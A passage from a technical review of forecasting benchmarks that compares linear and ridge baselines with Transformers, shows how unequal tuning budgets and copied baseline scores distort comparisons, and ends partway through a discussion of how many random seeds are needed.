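The proof covers FITS without its optional filter, which restricts the forecasts by discarding high frequencies. Toner and Darlow left the filter out because it usually makes forecasts less accurate.

NLinear constrains every row of its effective weight matrix to sum to one. It subtracts the last value from the window and adds it back to the forecasts. This changes only the weight on that value, which becomes the old weight plus one, minus the sum of the original row. RLinear, a linear model with the window normalisation that PatchTST also uses, has the same constraint and multiplies its constant term by the window's standard deviation σ.

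| Models | Forecast | Constraint on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, DLinear, FITS | Ax + b | None |
| NLinear | Ax + b | Each row sums to one |
| RLinear, FITS with normalisation | Ax + bσ | Each row sums to one |

When a linear forecaster is trained on squared error, there are no separate local minima in which training could get stuck, so models in the same row of the table should reach the same solution from the same data. Toner and Darlow checked this on ETTh1 with L = 720 and T = 336. After 50 passes through the data, the weights of four trained models with normalisation were nearly identical to those from the closed-form solution.

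FITS learns its constant term about L times more slowly than an ordinary linear layer would, because of the way it scales its Fourier transforms, so it behaves almost as if it had none. This seems to help on ETTh1 at T = 720, where, with normalisation, FITS has an MSE of 0.428 and least squares has 0.460. Toner and Darlow attribute the gain to less overfitting, and ridge regression, which is designed to limit overfitting, comes close with 0.436. The gain is therefore probably a side effect of training rather than a benefit of working with frequencies.

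### Closed-form and trained models compared

Toner and Darlow then compared two closed-form models, least squares with and without normalisation, against seven trained models on eight datasets at four horizons, using a 720-step window for every model. They report that the closed-form models did better in 23 of the 32 settings.

Most of the margins are tiny. To three decimal places, the better of the two closed-form models has the lowest MSE outright in 17 settings, ties for it in seven and loses in eight. On Traffic, all nine models are within 0.003 of one another at every horizon. The trained models also shared a single learning rate, so better training settings might have closed some of the gaps. The result shows that exact least squares is a dependable baseline, but it is weak evidence that least squares forecasts better than well-trained DLinear.

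Four of the eight losses are on Exchange-Rate, where exact least squares overfits badly. At T = 720, its MSE is 1.392 without normalisation and 0.992 with it. The trained plain linear model averages 0.717, with a standard deviation of 0.170 over seeds. The trained model uses the weights with the lowest validation error, which limits overfitting. With only a few thousand training windows and 720 weights for each forecast step, an exact fit needs a larger penalty or a shorter window.

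Normalisation matters much more than the choice between linear architectures. On ETTh2 at T = 720, it lowers the least-squares error from 0.900 to 0.380, but on Traffic it barely changes the error (0.450 against 0.448). Differences between DLinear, FITS and a plain linear layer therefore come mostly from training, whereas NLinear or RLinear can have a real advantage if the level of the series drifts. A results table with three models from the same class mainly repeats one baseline, and ridge regression with and without normalisation would be more informative.

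The closed-form fit is also fast. On ETTh1 it took about four seconds on an ordinary CPU, while DLinear took 18 to 28 seconds on a GPU. On Weather it took 49 to 60 seconds, compared with 18 to 26 minutes for DLinear. It needs more memory, but on Traffic and Electricity, fitting to a random sample of the training data gave almost the same accuracy.

In an appendix, Toner and Darlow compare normalised ridge regression with PatchTST. Ridge has the lower MSE in 21 of 32 settings, ties in two and loses in nine. They set the ridge penalty λ by hand, at 25,000 for the two hourly ETT datasets and 500 for the rest, and do not say where PatchTST's scores came from or how much tuning it had. On Weather, the linear models had separate weights for each series, a large advantage on that dataset. PatchTST wins at all four horizons on Traffic, by 6% at T = 96. Since ridge regression and least squares have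 equal errors on Traffic, overfitting is unlikely to explain why the linear model does worse there.

### A wider search for ridge regression

Toner and Darlow left the search for better settings to future work. In *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?*, Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026) searched over the window length, window normalisation method, ridge penalty and augmentation (adding altered copies of the training data) on eight standard datasets.

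The best window varied widely between series and often did not grow steadily with the horizon. Huang and colleagues fitted a power law, L ∝ Tᵃ, relating the best window L to the horizon T. The exponent a was 0.46 on ETTm2, so the best window grows about 2.5-fold as T goes from 96 to 720. On Exchange-Rate and Traffic, a was −0.19, so the best window shrinks by about a third over the same range.

They also found that normalising by only the latest part of the window was almost always better than using all of it. This is a compromise between NLinear, which uses just the last value, and RLinear, which uses the whole window. The best degree of weight sharing ranged from one set of weights for all series to a separate set for each.

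The searched models have one listed score per dataset, which appears to be for the horizon T = 96. The table compares these scores with the errors at that horizon in Toner and Darlow's appendix.

| MSE | Ridge, set by hand | Ridge, after the search | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | **0.366** | 0.369 | 0.372 |
| ETTh2 | **0.268** | **0.268** | 0.276 |
| ETTm1 | 0.307 | **0.297** | 0.303 |
| ETTm2 | 0.161 | **0.160** | 0.166 |
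| Electricity | 0.133 | 0.130 | **0.129** |
| Traffic | 0.385 | 0.379 | **0.360** |
| Weather | 0.142 | **0.141** | 0.148 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.085 | **0.081** | 0.093 |

The search reduced the error by 5% on Exchange-Rate and 3% on ETTm1. The other changes were smaller, with no improvement on ETTh2 and a slightly higher error on ETTh1. A ridge model with a long window and a rough guess at λ was already close to the best the search could find at this horizon.

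Huang and colleagues report that their ridge regression models beat Transformers and other neural networks on six of the eight datasets. The exceptions in their table are Traffic, where PatchTST's error is 5% lower, and Electricity, where the two nearly tie. But their abstract describes a tuning search only for ridge regression. If the neural networks kept their published configurations, the comparison reverses the bias of the early Transformer papers, because the simple model was tuned more carefully than its rivals. Tuning can easily change a lead of 1 to 5%. Brigato and colleagues, for example, lowered DLinear's error on Weather from 0.198 to 0.168. The result is therefore good evidence that ridge regression is a hard baseline to beat, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned Transformer on these six datasets.

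### Tuned regression against pretrained forecasters

A 2025 workshop paper, *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks*, applies the same idea to *GIFT-Eval* (2024), a benchmark suite with 17 original baselines ranging from statistical methods to pretrained forecasters. Comparisons on GIFT-Eval usually use only seasonal repetition or DLinear as the simple baseline. With careful tuning, plain linear regression did better than iTransformer and Chronos Base, a pretrained forecaster.

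The abstract reports this ranking without scores, margins or the range of settings searched, and it mentions careful tuning only for the regression. The comparison with Chronos Base is also between different tasks, because a pretrained forecaster can be applied to a new series without further training, while the regression learns from each dataset's own history. The result is relevant to anyone who has that history, but it does not show how well a linear model would forecast a series with almost no past data. It also does not cover current pretrained models, since Chronos Base is older than Chronos-2.

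*Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Zero-Shot Forecasting?* combines the two approaches. Its baseline extracts features with principal component analysis, a linear method that finds the main patterns of variation, and trains a linear layer on each target dataset. This baseline was competitive with leading pretrained forecasters, though it again had the advantage of training on the target data.

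### Autoregression on periodic benchmarks

In *Seeking SOTA*, Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue that simple models do well largely because the standard datasets are strongly periodic. Electricity use, traffic and weather repeat by the day, week or year, and these cycles continue into the test period. A model that captures the cycle has little left to learn, so small gains on these datasets may not carry over to less regular series. They ask for more varied datasets and for classical baselines in every paper on deep forecasting models.

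Their main evidence is a table of results on the four ETT datasets that includes autoregression, a classical method that forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of recent values. The version of autoregression shown below chooses its settings automatically. The table gives the MSE averaged over the four horizons and includes two rows from Toner and Darlow for comparison.

| Model and source | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
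|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, Saqur and colleagues | 0.395 | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.255 |
| TimeMixer++, Saqur and colleagues | 0.419 | 0.339 | 0.369 | 0.269 |
| PatchTST, Saqur and colleagues | 0.507 | 0.391 | 0.402 | 0.290 |
| PatchTST, Toner and Darlow | 0.420 | 0.343 | 0.354 | 0.256 |
| Ridge regression, Toner and Darlow | 0.408 | 0.332 | 0.356 | 0.249 |

Autoregression beats TimeMixer++, a 2025 neural network, in 14 of the 16 settings behind these averages. It beats PatchTST in all 16, with an average error 15% lower. However, Saqur and colleagues copied the networks' scores from the TimeMixer++ paper instead of training and tuning the networks themselves, and PatchTST does far worse in that paper than elsewhere. Against the PatchTST scores in Toner and Darlow, autoregression wins in only 11 settings, and its average lead falls to 2%.

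A method from the 1950s still roughly matches PatchTST on these datasets, which counts against complex models. Autoregression normally forecasts one step at a time, so the result also suggests that iteration was not the only reason the classical baselines looked so poor in 2021. But the table covers only ETT data. It leaves out Traffic, which is also strongly periodic and is where PatchTST's advantage over linear models is clearest, so periodicity alone doesn't make a dataset easy for a linear model.

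### What a linear forecaster cannot represent

A linear forecaster can continue a wide range of series without error. It continues any straight line with the rule y(t) = 2y(t−1) − y(t−2), and any sine wave of frequency ω with y(t) = 2cos(ω) y(t−1) − y(t−2), whatever the wave's height or starting point. Longer rules handle sums of such components. Bosch (2026), in slides related to *Characteristic Root Analysis and Regularization for Linear Time Series Forecasting* (2025), gives the example of 0.01t² + sin t, which needs only five past values. The same five weights would also forecast −3t + 5 sin t. This helps explain why linear models do well on data with stable trends and cycles, although real data also contain noise.

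A linear forecaster applies the same weights whatever values the input window contains. Electricity demand, for example, may rise in very cold weather because of heating and in very hot weather because of air conditioning. The effect of one more degree then depends on the current temperature, but a linear model must assign the same effect at every temperature.

A linear model can fail completely even when the series follows a simple rule. For example, x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)) produces chaotic values between 0 and 1. A model that can square its input forecasts the next value exactly. But successive values are uncorrelated, so the best linear forecast is always their mean, 0.5, however long the input window is.

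Datasets that expose this weakness must contain a non-linear pattern that is also predictable. One example is the simulated chaotic systems in the previous section, where DLinear came last on five of six. Electricity load may be another. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) reports that Transformers outperformed established methods on three load datasets. Its linear model was properly tuned, with a search that included windows of 168, 336 and 720 steps, so a short history is unlikely to explain its weaker results.

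Hard datasets may not suit this purpose. Saqur and colleagues recommend adding series with sudden breaks and changing volatility. But no model can forecast a break that nothing in the past signals, and changing volatility affects a forecast's uncertainty more than its best single value. A more direct test is to give ridge regression and a small non-linear network the same inputs and a comparable hyperparameter search. If the network has clearly lower error, the dataset contains non-linear structure that a Transformer might also use.

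### Copied baseline scores

When papers copy baseline scores from earlier tables, the same model name can stand for very different results. These are four MSEs for DLinear on ETTm2 at T = 336:

| Where the score appears | How the paper obtained it | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and Darlow | Own runs, 720-step window | 0.267 |
| Saqur and colleagues, first DLinear row | Original 2022 result, 336-step window | 0.281 |
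| *Dynamic TMoE* | Listed for a 96-step window | 0.343 |
| Saqur and colleagues, second DLinear row | Copied from the TimeMixer++ paper | 0.382 |

The highest score is 43% above the lowest. *Dynamic TMoE*'s own model has an MSE of 0.290 in this setting, which is 15% better than the 0.343 it reports for DLinear but 9% worse than DLinear with a 720-step window. The table in *Dynamic TMoE* is consistent because all its models use 96-step windows, but its DLinear score does not belong in a table of results from longer windows.

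Reruns can also come out worse than published scores. Saqur and colleagues ran SparseTSF on ETTh2 at T = 720 and got 0.383, compared with the published 0.307. The dropped test batch described earlier may explain part of this gap, since dropping it made results on ETTh2 look better. Copying the published score would have made the baseline too strong.

Some bad baseline scores are easy to spot. *Compose the Horizon* (2026) says that its baseline figures come from "official releases or faithful re-implementations". With a 96-step window on ETTh1, it lists SparseTSF's error as 0.749 for 96-step forecasts and 0.659 for 192-step forecasts, although the longer forecast should be harder. If the first 96 steps were equally accurate in both forecasts, steps 97 to 192 would need an average error of only 0.569. The plain linear model scored 0.400 and 0.438 with the same window, so SparseTSF should be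 rerun before anyone uses these figures.

For its comparison at longer windows, *Paloma* (2026) copies its baseline scores from the paper on another forecaster, GTR, and so inherits that paper's omission of ridge regression. On ETTm2 with a 720-step window, Paloma's errors at the four horizons are 0.157, 0.214, 0.263 and 0.352. Ridge regression with the same window had errors of 0.161, 0.216, 0.268 and 0.349 in 2024, so Paloma's errors are 1 to 2% lower at three horizons and slightly higher at the fourth.

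At a minimum, researchers should rerun the strongest competitor and the simple baselines, which take seconds or minutes to run. Before tuning the competitor for the new comparison, they should check that their code reproduces its published score under the original settings. For any score they copy, they should state the source, the look-back window and the number of seeds, and look for other published values. If the published values differ by more than the new model's lead, the copied score cannot support a claim of improvement.

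## Dividing the tuning budget fairly

A researcher who reruns every baseline on the same data can still favour the new model by trying more configurations of it. A model's tuning budget is the number of trials (configurations trained and scored on the validation split), the computing time and the range of settings the researcher allows it before picking the best trial. The lowest of 40 validation errors tends to be lower than the lowest of five, so a model with a larger budget can look better than an equally good one.

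Language modelling had this problem earlier. In 2017, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom ran large automated searches for several recurrent networks and found that the LSTM, a design from the 1990s, did better than newer networks that had supposedly overtaken it. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) reports that one of their LSTM results came after 1,500 rounds of search.

### Forty trials against five

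Suppose a researcher runs n trials of model A and m trials of model B, and all the errors come independently from the same continuous distribution, so neither model is better. Each of the n + m trials is then equally likely to have the lowest error. The probability that this trial belongs to A is

P(A wins) = n / (n + m)

With 40 trials for A and five for B, A wins 40/45, or 89%, of the time. If B gets only one trial, A wins 98% of the time. These odds hold for any shape of distribution.

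The size of the false lead does depend on the shape. If the errors are normal with a mean of 0.420 and a standard deviation of 0.010, the lowest of n errors averages

0.420 − 0.010 cₙ

where cₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Trials | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cₙ | 0 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.16 | 2.43 |
| Expected lowest MSE | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.405 | 0.401 | 0.398 | 0.396 |

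The best of 40 trials has an average error of about 0.398, an apparent gain of 5% over a single trial and 2.4% over the best of five. Many published leads in long-horizon forecasting are no larger than this. Additional trials soon help less, and doubling the budget from 40 to 80 trials lowers the expected error by less than 0.003.

### Selecting on validation data

These figures apply when a researcher chooses a configuration by the same error they report, as when tuning on the test split. If the researcher chooses it on validation data instead, some of its apparent advantage is luck on the validation period and does not carry over to the test period.

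If validation and test errors are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and the test errors have the same mean and spread as above, the selected configuration has an expected test error of

0.420 − 0.010 ρ cₙ

With ρ = 0.5, the best of 40 trials averages 0.409 instead of 0.398, and the model with 40 trials beats the one with five about 65% of the time instead of 89%. With ρ = 0, the validation errors carry no information about the test period, so the search is no better than a random choice and each model wins half the time.

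Anyone who uses that configuration gets the remaining gain. But the other model would have gained as much from the same search, so the gain isn't evidence that the architecture is better.

A hyperparameter search can increase test error. *xPatch* reports results for the same models before and after a search. On Exchange-Rate, four of the seven searched models had a higher MSE afterwards, including iTransformer (0.360 before, 0.458 after) and PatchTST (0.364 before, 0.405 after). If the searches included the original settings and selected by validation error, then validation error predicted test error poorly. That would not be surprising, because the validation split has only about 760 daily readings and exchange rates drift.

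### When errors are not normal

Real forecast errors are not normal either. Noise in the data sets a floor that no configuration can beat, while a bad learning rate can push the error far above the average. A simple model of this is a floor f plus an exponentially distributed excess with mean s. The probability that one trial's excess is above x is exp(−x/s), so the probability that all n trials are above x is exp(−nx/s). That is again an exponential distribution, with mean s/n, and the lowest error averages

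f + s/n

With f = 0.400 and s = 0.020, a single trial still averages 0.420. The best of five averages 0.404, and the best of 40 averages 0.4005. The model with 40 trials still has the lowest error 89% of the time, but its average lead is only 0.9%.

The trials may not be independent, because many search programs base each new trial on earlier results. Two models will also rarely have the same distribution of errors. One may be good at almost any setting, while another is poor at most and excellent at a few.

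### Expected error as a function of budget

Dodge and colleagues proposed a way to show this difference from the trials that a researcher has already run. They worked with accuracy, where higher is better, but the derivation is the same for errors. The lowest of n independent errors is above a value e only if all n are above it:

P(lowest of n > e) = P(error > e)ⁿ

The probability on the right is unknown, but the fraction of completed trials with an error above e estimates it. With B completed trials in order from the lowest error e₁ to the highest e_B, the estimated average for the best of n trials is

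Ê(n) = Σᵢ eᵢ [ ((B − i + 1)/B)ⁿ − ((B − i)/B)ⁿ ]

The term in square brackets is the probability that eᵢ is the lowest error in n draws from the B trials. For example, suppose four trials had errors of 0.40, 0.41, 0.43 and 0.48. For n = 1, each error has a weight of 1/4, and the estimate is their mean, 0.430. For n = 2, the weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, and the estimate falls to 0.414. For n = 4, it is 0.405.

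The last figure is too high, because running these four trials always finds the error of 0.400. The formula draws with replacement, so it can draw the same trial twice and miss the best one. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) re-examines this estimator. Drawing without replacement removes the bias and gives 0.408 for n = 2 and 0.400 for n = 4. Neither version needs extra training runs, but the curve should stop at B, because B trials do not show what a longer search would find. Both versions also assume random search, in which the trials are independent.

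Two such curves can cross. In this invented example, a linear model has a narrow range of errors, while a Transformer has a lower floor and a much wider range:

| Trials for each model | 1 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.410 + 0.010/n | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.411 | 0.411 | 0.410 |
| Transformer, 0.400 + 0.080/n | 0.480 | 0.416 | 0.411 | 0.408 | 0.402 |

The linear model is better when each model gets fewer than seven tuning trials, and the Transformer is better with more. Two researchers who gave each model five and 40 trials respectively would reach opposite conclusions, each correct for that budget. If the linear model got 40 trials and the Transformer five, the linear model would lead by 1.4%.

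Dodge and colleagues found that which of two text classifiers performed better depended on the tuning budget. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a convolutional network on film reviews with five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network had the higher expected accuracy for larger budgets. The best validation accuracies were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network.

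The crossing comes much later if computing time is the budget. A logistic regression trial took 1.56 seconds and a network trial 39 seconds, so all 50 logistic regression trials fitted into the time of two network trials. The network needed 16 trials, or more than ten minutes, to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%, which was still below the best that logistic regression had found in 78 seconds. (The network ran on a GPU and logistic regression on an ordinary processor, so the times are only roughly comparable.)

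Few papers gave readers enough information to judge such effects. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference. Of these, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the search range.

### What an equal budget can mean

Equal budgets sound simple, but a researcher has to decide what to make equal, and each choice helps a different kind of model.

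| What the models share | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Number of trials | Models with few important settings, and slow models, whose cost does not count |
| GPU-hours | Models that train quickly |
| Search range | Models whose good settings lie inside the shared range |
| Hours of human effort | Models that the researchers already know well |
| Use of published defaults | Established models, on the datasets their designers used |

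The same number of trials can cover very different shares of two models' possible configurations. The hyperparameter values searched in *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) give 180 possible configurations for DLinear and 38,880 for PatchTST. Forty trials would cover at most 22% of DLinear's configurations and 0.1% of PatchTST's.

Comparing the number of combinations exaggerates PatchTST's disadvantage, though. The probability that at least one of n random trials lands among the best 5% of configurations is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, however many configurations there are, which gives 23% for five trials and 87% for 40. But how good the best 5% are can differ between models. If several settings have to be right at once, a configuration in the best 5% may still be well short of the optimum.

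Often only a few hyperparameters matter. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned ten algorithms that learn tasks such as controlling robots and playing games from recorded data. Most of the algorithms were sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters, but which ones often changed with the dataset.

Giving each model the same number of **GPU-hours** accounts for differences in training speed, but it can give fast models far more trials. In *xPatch*'s timings, a training step took 0.42 milliseconds for DLinear and 6.62 for PatchTST. If both needed the same number of steps, 40 PatchTST trials would take as long as 630 DLinear trials. This comparison is sensible for a company with a fixed computing bill. It is less suitable for finding out what each architecture can achieve, since the Transformer's search may end long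 before its errors level off. With ridge regression, it is also unclear what counts as a trial, because one decomposition of the data can be reused for every penalty.

A shared search range for learning rates can favor one model, because it may include that model's best rate and exclude another's. Separate ranges can also be unequal. In the neural-activity benchmark, DLinear's look-back windows range from 140 to 315 steps and PatchTST's from 35 to 245, so only DLinear could use windows longer than 245 steps.

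Omi and colleagues give a useful way to check search ranges. They calculated the share of trials with at least one setting within 5% of the edge of its range, and compared that share in the best 10% of trials with the share in all trials. If good configurations cluster near the edges, the range is probably too narrow. The median difference was only 0.1 percentage points, and the largest was 4.8 points, for an algorithm called CQL.

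**Human effort.** Designers of a new model usually try many versions before the search they report, and they rarely count those attempts. Dodge and colleagues estimated this hidden effort for BiDAF, a question-answering model. They found that random search needed 55 trials and 18 GPU-days for its expected score to match the published one. They suspected that the original designers had combined intuition with extensive tuning, but the BiDAF paper described neither. Giving each model equal working hours would not solve this problem, because someone who has spent a year on one model needs less time to find good settings for it.

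**Prior tuning.** Published defaults contain the results of earlier searches. A model's official configuration may be better than anything a short new search would find on a dataset such as ETTh1, but it may be poor on a new dataset. Omi and colleagues compared their tuned models with versions using the original authors' recommended settings or the closest available ones. On the 49 datasets that both sets of runs covered, tuning moved the algorithm IQL from behind the algorithm BCQ to ahead of it.

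*GIFT-Eval* combines several of these budgets in one benchmark. Each neural network trained for the benchmark got 15 search trials on each of 97 tasks, or 1,455 in all. The pretrained forecasters ran in their public versions without search, but their developers had already used a great deal of computing to develop them. The statistical methods had a limit of one day per dataset, so the researchers cut long series to 1,000 values, which is less than six weeks of hourly data.

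Giving each model the same number of tuning trials is usually the best starting point for comparing architectures, provided the researcher also corrects for the other differences. Each model can have its own search range if the researcher checks whether the best settings lie at the edges. The published configuration can count as one of the trials, so that no model does worse than its default just because the search missed it. Reporting GPU-hours beside the errors lets readers with less computing power draw their own conclusions.

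### One benchmark with two rankings

As described earlier, PatchTST overtook iTransformer in the averages from TSLib once each model had a search. The figures that Brigato and colleagues quote also include a third leading model, the feedforward network N-BEATS:

| Average MSE | Shared settings | After a search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | **0.342** | 0.317 | 7% |
| N-BEATS | 0.371 | 0.313 | 16% |
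| PatchTST | 0.373 | **0.305** | 18% |

The search reverses the whole ranking. The table also shows that if a paper tuned only its own model, any of the three could appear as the clear winner: iTransformer would lead the next model by 15%, PatchTST by 11%, and N-BEATS by 8%.

Much of the reversal may come from the look-back window. In TSLib's current procedure, the shared setting fixes the window at 96 steps but still lets the depth and width of each network be tuned. The other setting also tunes the window, from 96 to 512 steps. If the averages above came from the same procedure, the longer windows would be the main reason PatchTST gained so much more than iTransformer.

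The TimeMixer paper also reported results both ways. According to Brigato and colleagues, TimeMixer had the lowest MSE in 93.8% of settings when all models shared hyperparameters and in 81.2% after a search. In most of the remaining settings after the search, it came second to PatchTST. Brigato and colleagues ran a similar search and found TimeMixer, PatchTST and iTransformer about equally good.

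*xPatch* contains an accidental example of unequal search. Its first comparison uses shared settings, with a 96-step window for most datasets, and TimesNet has a lower average MSE than DLinear on eight of ten datasets. For its second comparison, *xPatch* searched the hyperparameters of seven models, including DLinear but not TimesNet, and DLinear has the lower error on seven of the ten. TimesNet's scores are the same in both comparisons for nine datasets, so almost all of the change comes from DLinear.

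The researchers left TimesNet out because they searched only the models that benefited from a longer window. But they say their search resembled TimeMixer's, which also covered the learning rate and network size, and tuning those might have helped TimesNet too. The second table is therefore a poor guide to TimesNet, though it is a fair guide to the seven searched models.

A hyperparameter search for both models can widen a new model's lead. Over the same ten datasets, xPatch's average advantage over PatchTST grew from 4.8% under shared settings to 7.9% after the search.

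### Giving the new idea more trials

An unequal tuning budget is less of a problem when the model with the smaller budget wins because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, raising that budget will not overturn the result. If the model with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the model, the budget or both.

Zucchi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used an unequal budget of this kind in *Adaptive Patching Is Harder Than It Looks for Time-Series Forecasting*. PatchTST uses patches of equal length, while adaptive patching varies the length, usually giving busy stretches shorter patches. The researchers built a uniform version of each of three adaptive models, using one patch length throughout and keeping the rest of the model as similar as possible. Among the adaptive models, EntroPE places patch boundaries where the next value is hard to predict, HDMixer learns to stretch and shift its patches,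 and TimeMosaic chooses among several lengths for each region.

The researchers searched more configurations of the adaptive versions than of the uniform ones. For EntroPE, they searched 12 adaptive and 5 uniform configurations. They trained every configuration with three seeds on each of the 32 combinations of eight datasets and four horizons. For each combination, they selected the configuration of each version with the lowest average validation error, trained it with five new seeds, and scored those runs on the test split. Tuning EntroPE therefore took (12 + 5) × 3 × 32 = 1,632 runs. The three models together took 4,800 tuning runs and 960 final runs.

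| | EntroPE | HDMixer | TimeMosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive configurations | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| Uniform configurations | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Adaptive wins expected from n/(n + m) | 71% | 76% | 75% |
| Adaptive wins observed | 44% | 28% | 63% |
| Average reduction in MSE from uniform patches | 0.2% | 1.8% | −0.1% |

If adaptive and uniform patches were equally good, the adaptive versions' extra configurations should have helped them win more than half of the settings. Only TimeMosaic's adaptive version did so, and the average difference there was 0.1%. In 79% of all 96 comparisons, the two versions differed by no more than 2%. The largest exception was HDMixer on Electricity, where uniform patches lowered the average error by 10%. The uniform version of HDMixer also trained almost six times as fast.

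The expected percentages are better read as upper limits than as predictions, because they are calculated as if every configuration were an independent draw and nothing were lost by selecting on validation data. TimeMosaic's nine adaptive configurations differ only in two settings of the part that chooses patch lengths. If those settings hardly matter, nine trials may give little more advantage than one. The range did not entirely favour the adaptive versions, since HDMixer's uniform version could use patches of four steps while the adaptive grid started at eight.

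Even so, the null result is more convincing than it would have been with equal budgets. The adaptive versions had two to three times as many configurations, so the result is hard to blame on a lack of tuning. It does not prove that the two kinds of patch are equally accurate. Zucchi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any of the 96 settings, but their test compared five pairs of runs. The smallest possible p-value with five pairs is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the difference was. The small average effects are better evidence of similar accuracy than the lack of significance is.

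### Earlier training as part of the budget

HopFormer (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a forecaster for groups of related series, won several comparisons in which it had a larger budget than its baselines. Its first stage predicts each series from covariates such as prices and calendar information, using a weighted combination of eight regression models. Its second stage adapts Chronos-Bolt Small, a pretrained Transformer, to forecast what the regressions leave unexplained.

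Zhang and colleagues compared HopFormer with ten neural baselines on six datasets. They chose every model's window and learning rate by validation error and used three seeds for models with random training. But they also searched over two settings that control how HopFormer combines the regressions, and its Transformer was pretrained on many other datasets, while the ten baselines started from random weights.

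The paper acknowledges this difference. As a control, it also reports results for the same pretrained Transformer without the regressions, both unchanged and after adapting it to each dataset. The errors below are MASE, for which lower is better.

| MASE | Electricity prices | Favorita grocery sales | Rossmann drugstore sales | Synthetic electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopFormer | **0.524** | 1.743 | 0.784 | **0.175** |
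| Best of the ten baselines | 0.596 | 1.822 | **0.718** | 0.379 |
| Pretrained Transformer, adapted | 0.528 | **1.682** | 0.748 | 0.608 |
| Pretrained Transformer, as it came | 0.563 | 1.742 | 0.846 | 0.753 |

On Favorita, HopFormer beats all ten baselines by at least 4%. But the pretrained Transformer matches HopFormer without adaptation and beats it with adaptation, so the lead over the baselines seems to come from pretraining rather than from HopFormer's two-stage design. The same is true of most of its lead on electricity prices. The design clearly helps on the synthetic electricity data, although HopFormer had the exact future values of the covariates there, which forecasters seldom have in practice. On Rossmann, DLinear, the simplest baseline, has the lowest error in the table.

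Counting tuning trials does not reveal the effect of pretrained weights. When one model starts with them, the comparison needs a second model that has the same weights but not the new idea.

### How many trials are enough

The best evidence on the number of trials comes from outside forecasting. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies on 114 datasets, with 200 trials for most algorithm-dataset pairs. They then asked how closely a shorter search would have reproduced the full search's results.

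For continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A search can therefore find a good configuration of every model well before it ranks the models reliably. For discrete control, tested here on Atari games, the ranking nearly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept improving.

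Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. Forecasting models may need more or fewer, since their errors have different distributions and often differ by only 1 or 2%. Models with similar errors need a longer search than models that are far apart. A researcher can check whether the search was long enough by plotting each model's expected error against the number of trials. If the curves are still falling or about to cross at the end of the search, the ranking could still change.

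The same study suggests that running extra seeds cannot replace running extra trials. Scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of algorithm-dataset pairs. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so seeds matter more once the search has found good configurations.

### Counting the runs

A fair search for a small comparison is large but manageable. Suppose a researcher compares a linear model with a Transformer on eight datasets at four horizons, gives each model 40 trials in every setting, and trains each selected configuration with five final seeds:

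| Stage | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 2 models × 8 datasets × 4 horizons × 40 trials | 2,560 |
| Final runs | 2 models × 8 datasets × 4 horizons × 5 seeds | 320 |
| Total | | 2,880 |

At an average of ten minutes per run, this would take 480 GPU-hours, or 20 days on a single GPU. The Transformer would account for most of that time. Training each trial with three seeds, as Zucchi and colleagues did, would raise the number of tuning runs to 7,680. With one seed per trial, tuning at one horizon and reusing the configuration at the other three would reduce the number to 640, but the chosen window or learning rate might suit only that horizon.

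Giving one model five trials per setting instead of 40 would save 1,120 runs, or 39% of the total. But if the two models were equally good, the one still given 40 would have up to an 89% chance of winning each setting.

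## Deciding how many seeds to run and what to report

If error varies across seeds by more than the gap between two models, a single run of each can easily make the worse model look better, even if both were tuned fairly.

### What a seed changes

The seed controls the initial weights, the order of the training windows, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Some models also use random numbers elsewhere, as Informer does when it samples keys. A new seed leaves the configuration, the data split and the test period unchanged, so the spread of errors over seeds measures luck in training for one configuration on one test period. It does not show how the model would do next year or after a new hyperparameter search.

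Ridge regression has no seed, so its score is the same on every run, while a network's score varies. A fair comparison therefore uses the network's average over several seeds rather than a single run. Suppose ridge regression has an MSE of 0.400, while a network averages 0.402 with a standard deviation of 0.003 over seeds. If the network's MSE is normally distributed across seeds, one run beats ridge regression 25% of the time, and at least one of five runs does so 77% of the time. A researcher who keeps rerunning the network will soon find a seed that beats ridge regression, even though the network is worse on average.

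### How many seeds a small gap needs

Now suppose that both models are networks, with a true gap of 0.002 between their average errors and a standard deviation of 0.003 each. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.003, or about 0.0042. The probability that the worse model comes out ahead is

P(wrong order) = Φ(−0.002 / 0.0042) ≈ 32%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With n seeds per model, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to 0.003 √(2/n).

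A t-test compares the observed gap with the spread between runs. At the usual two-sided 5% level, the gap has to exceed

t × s × √(2/n)

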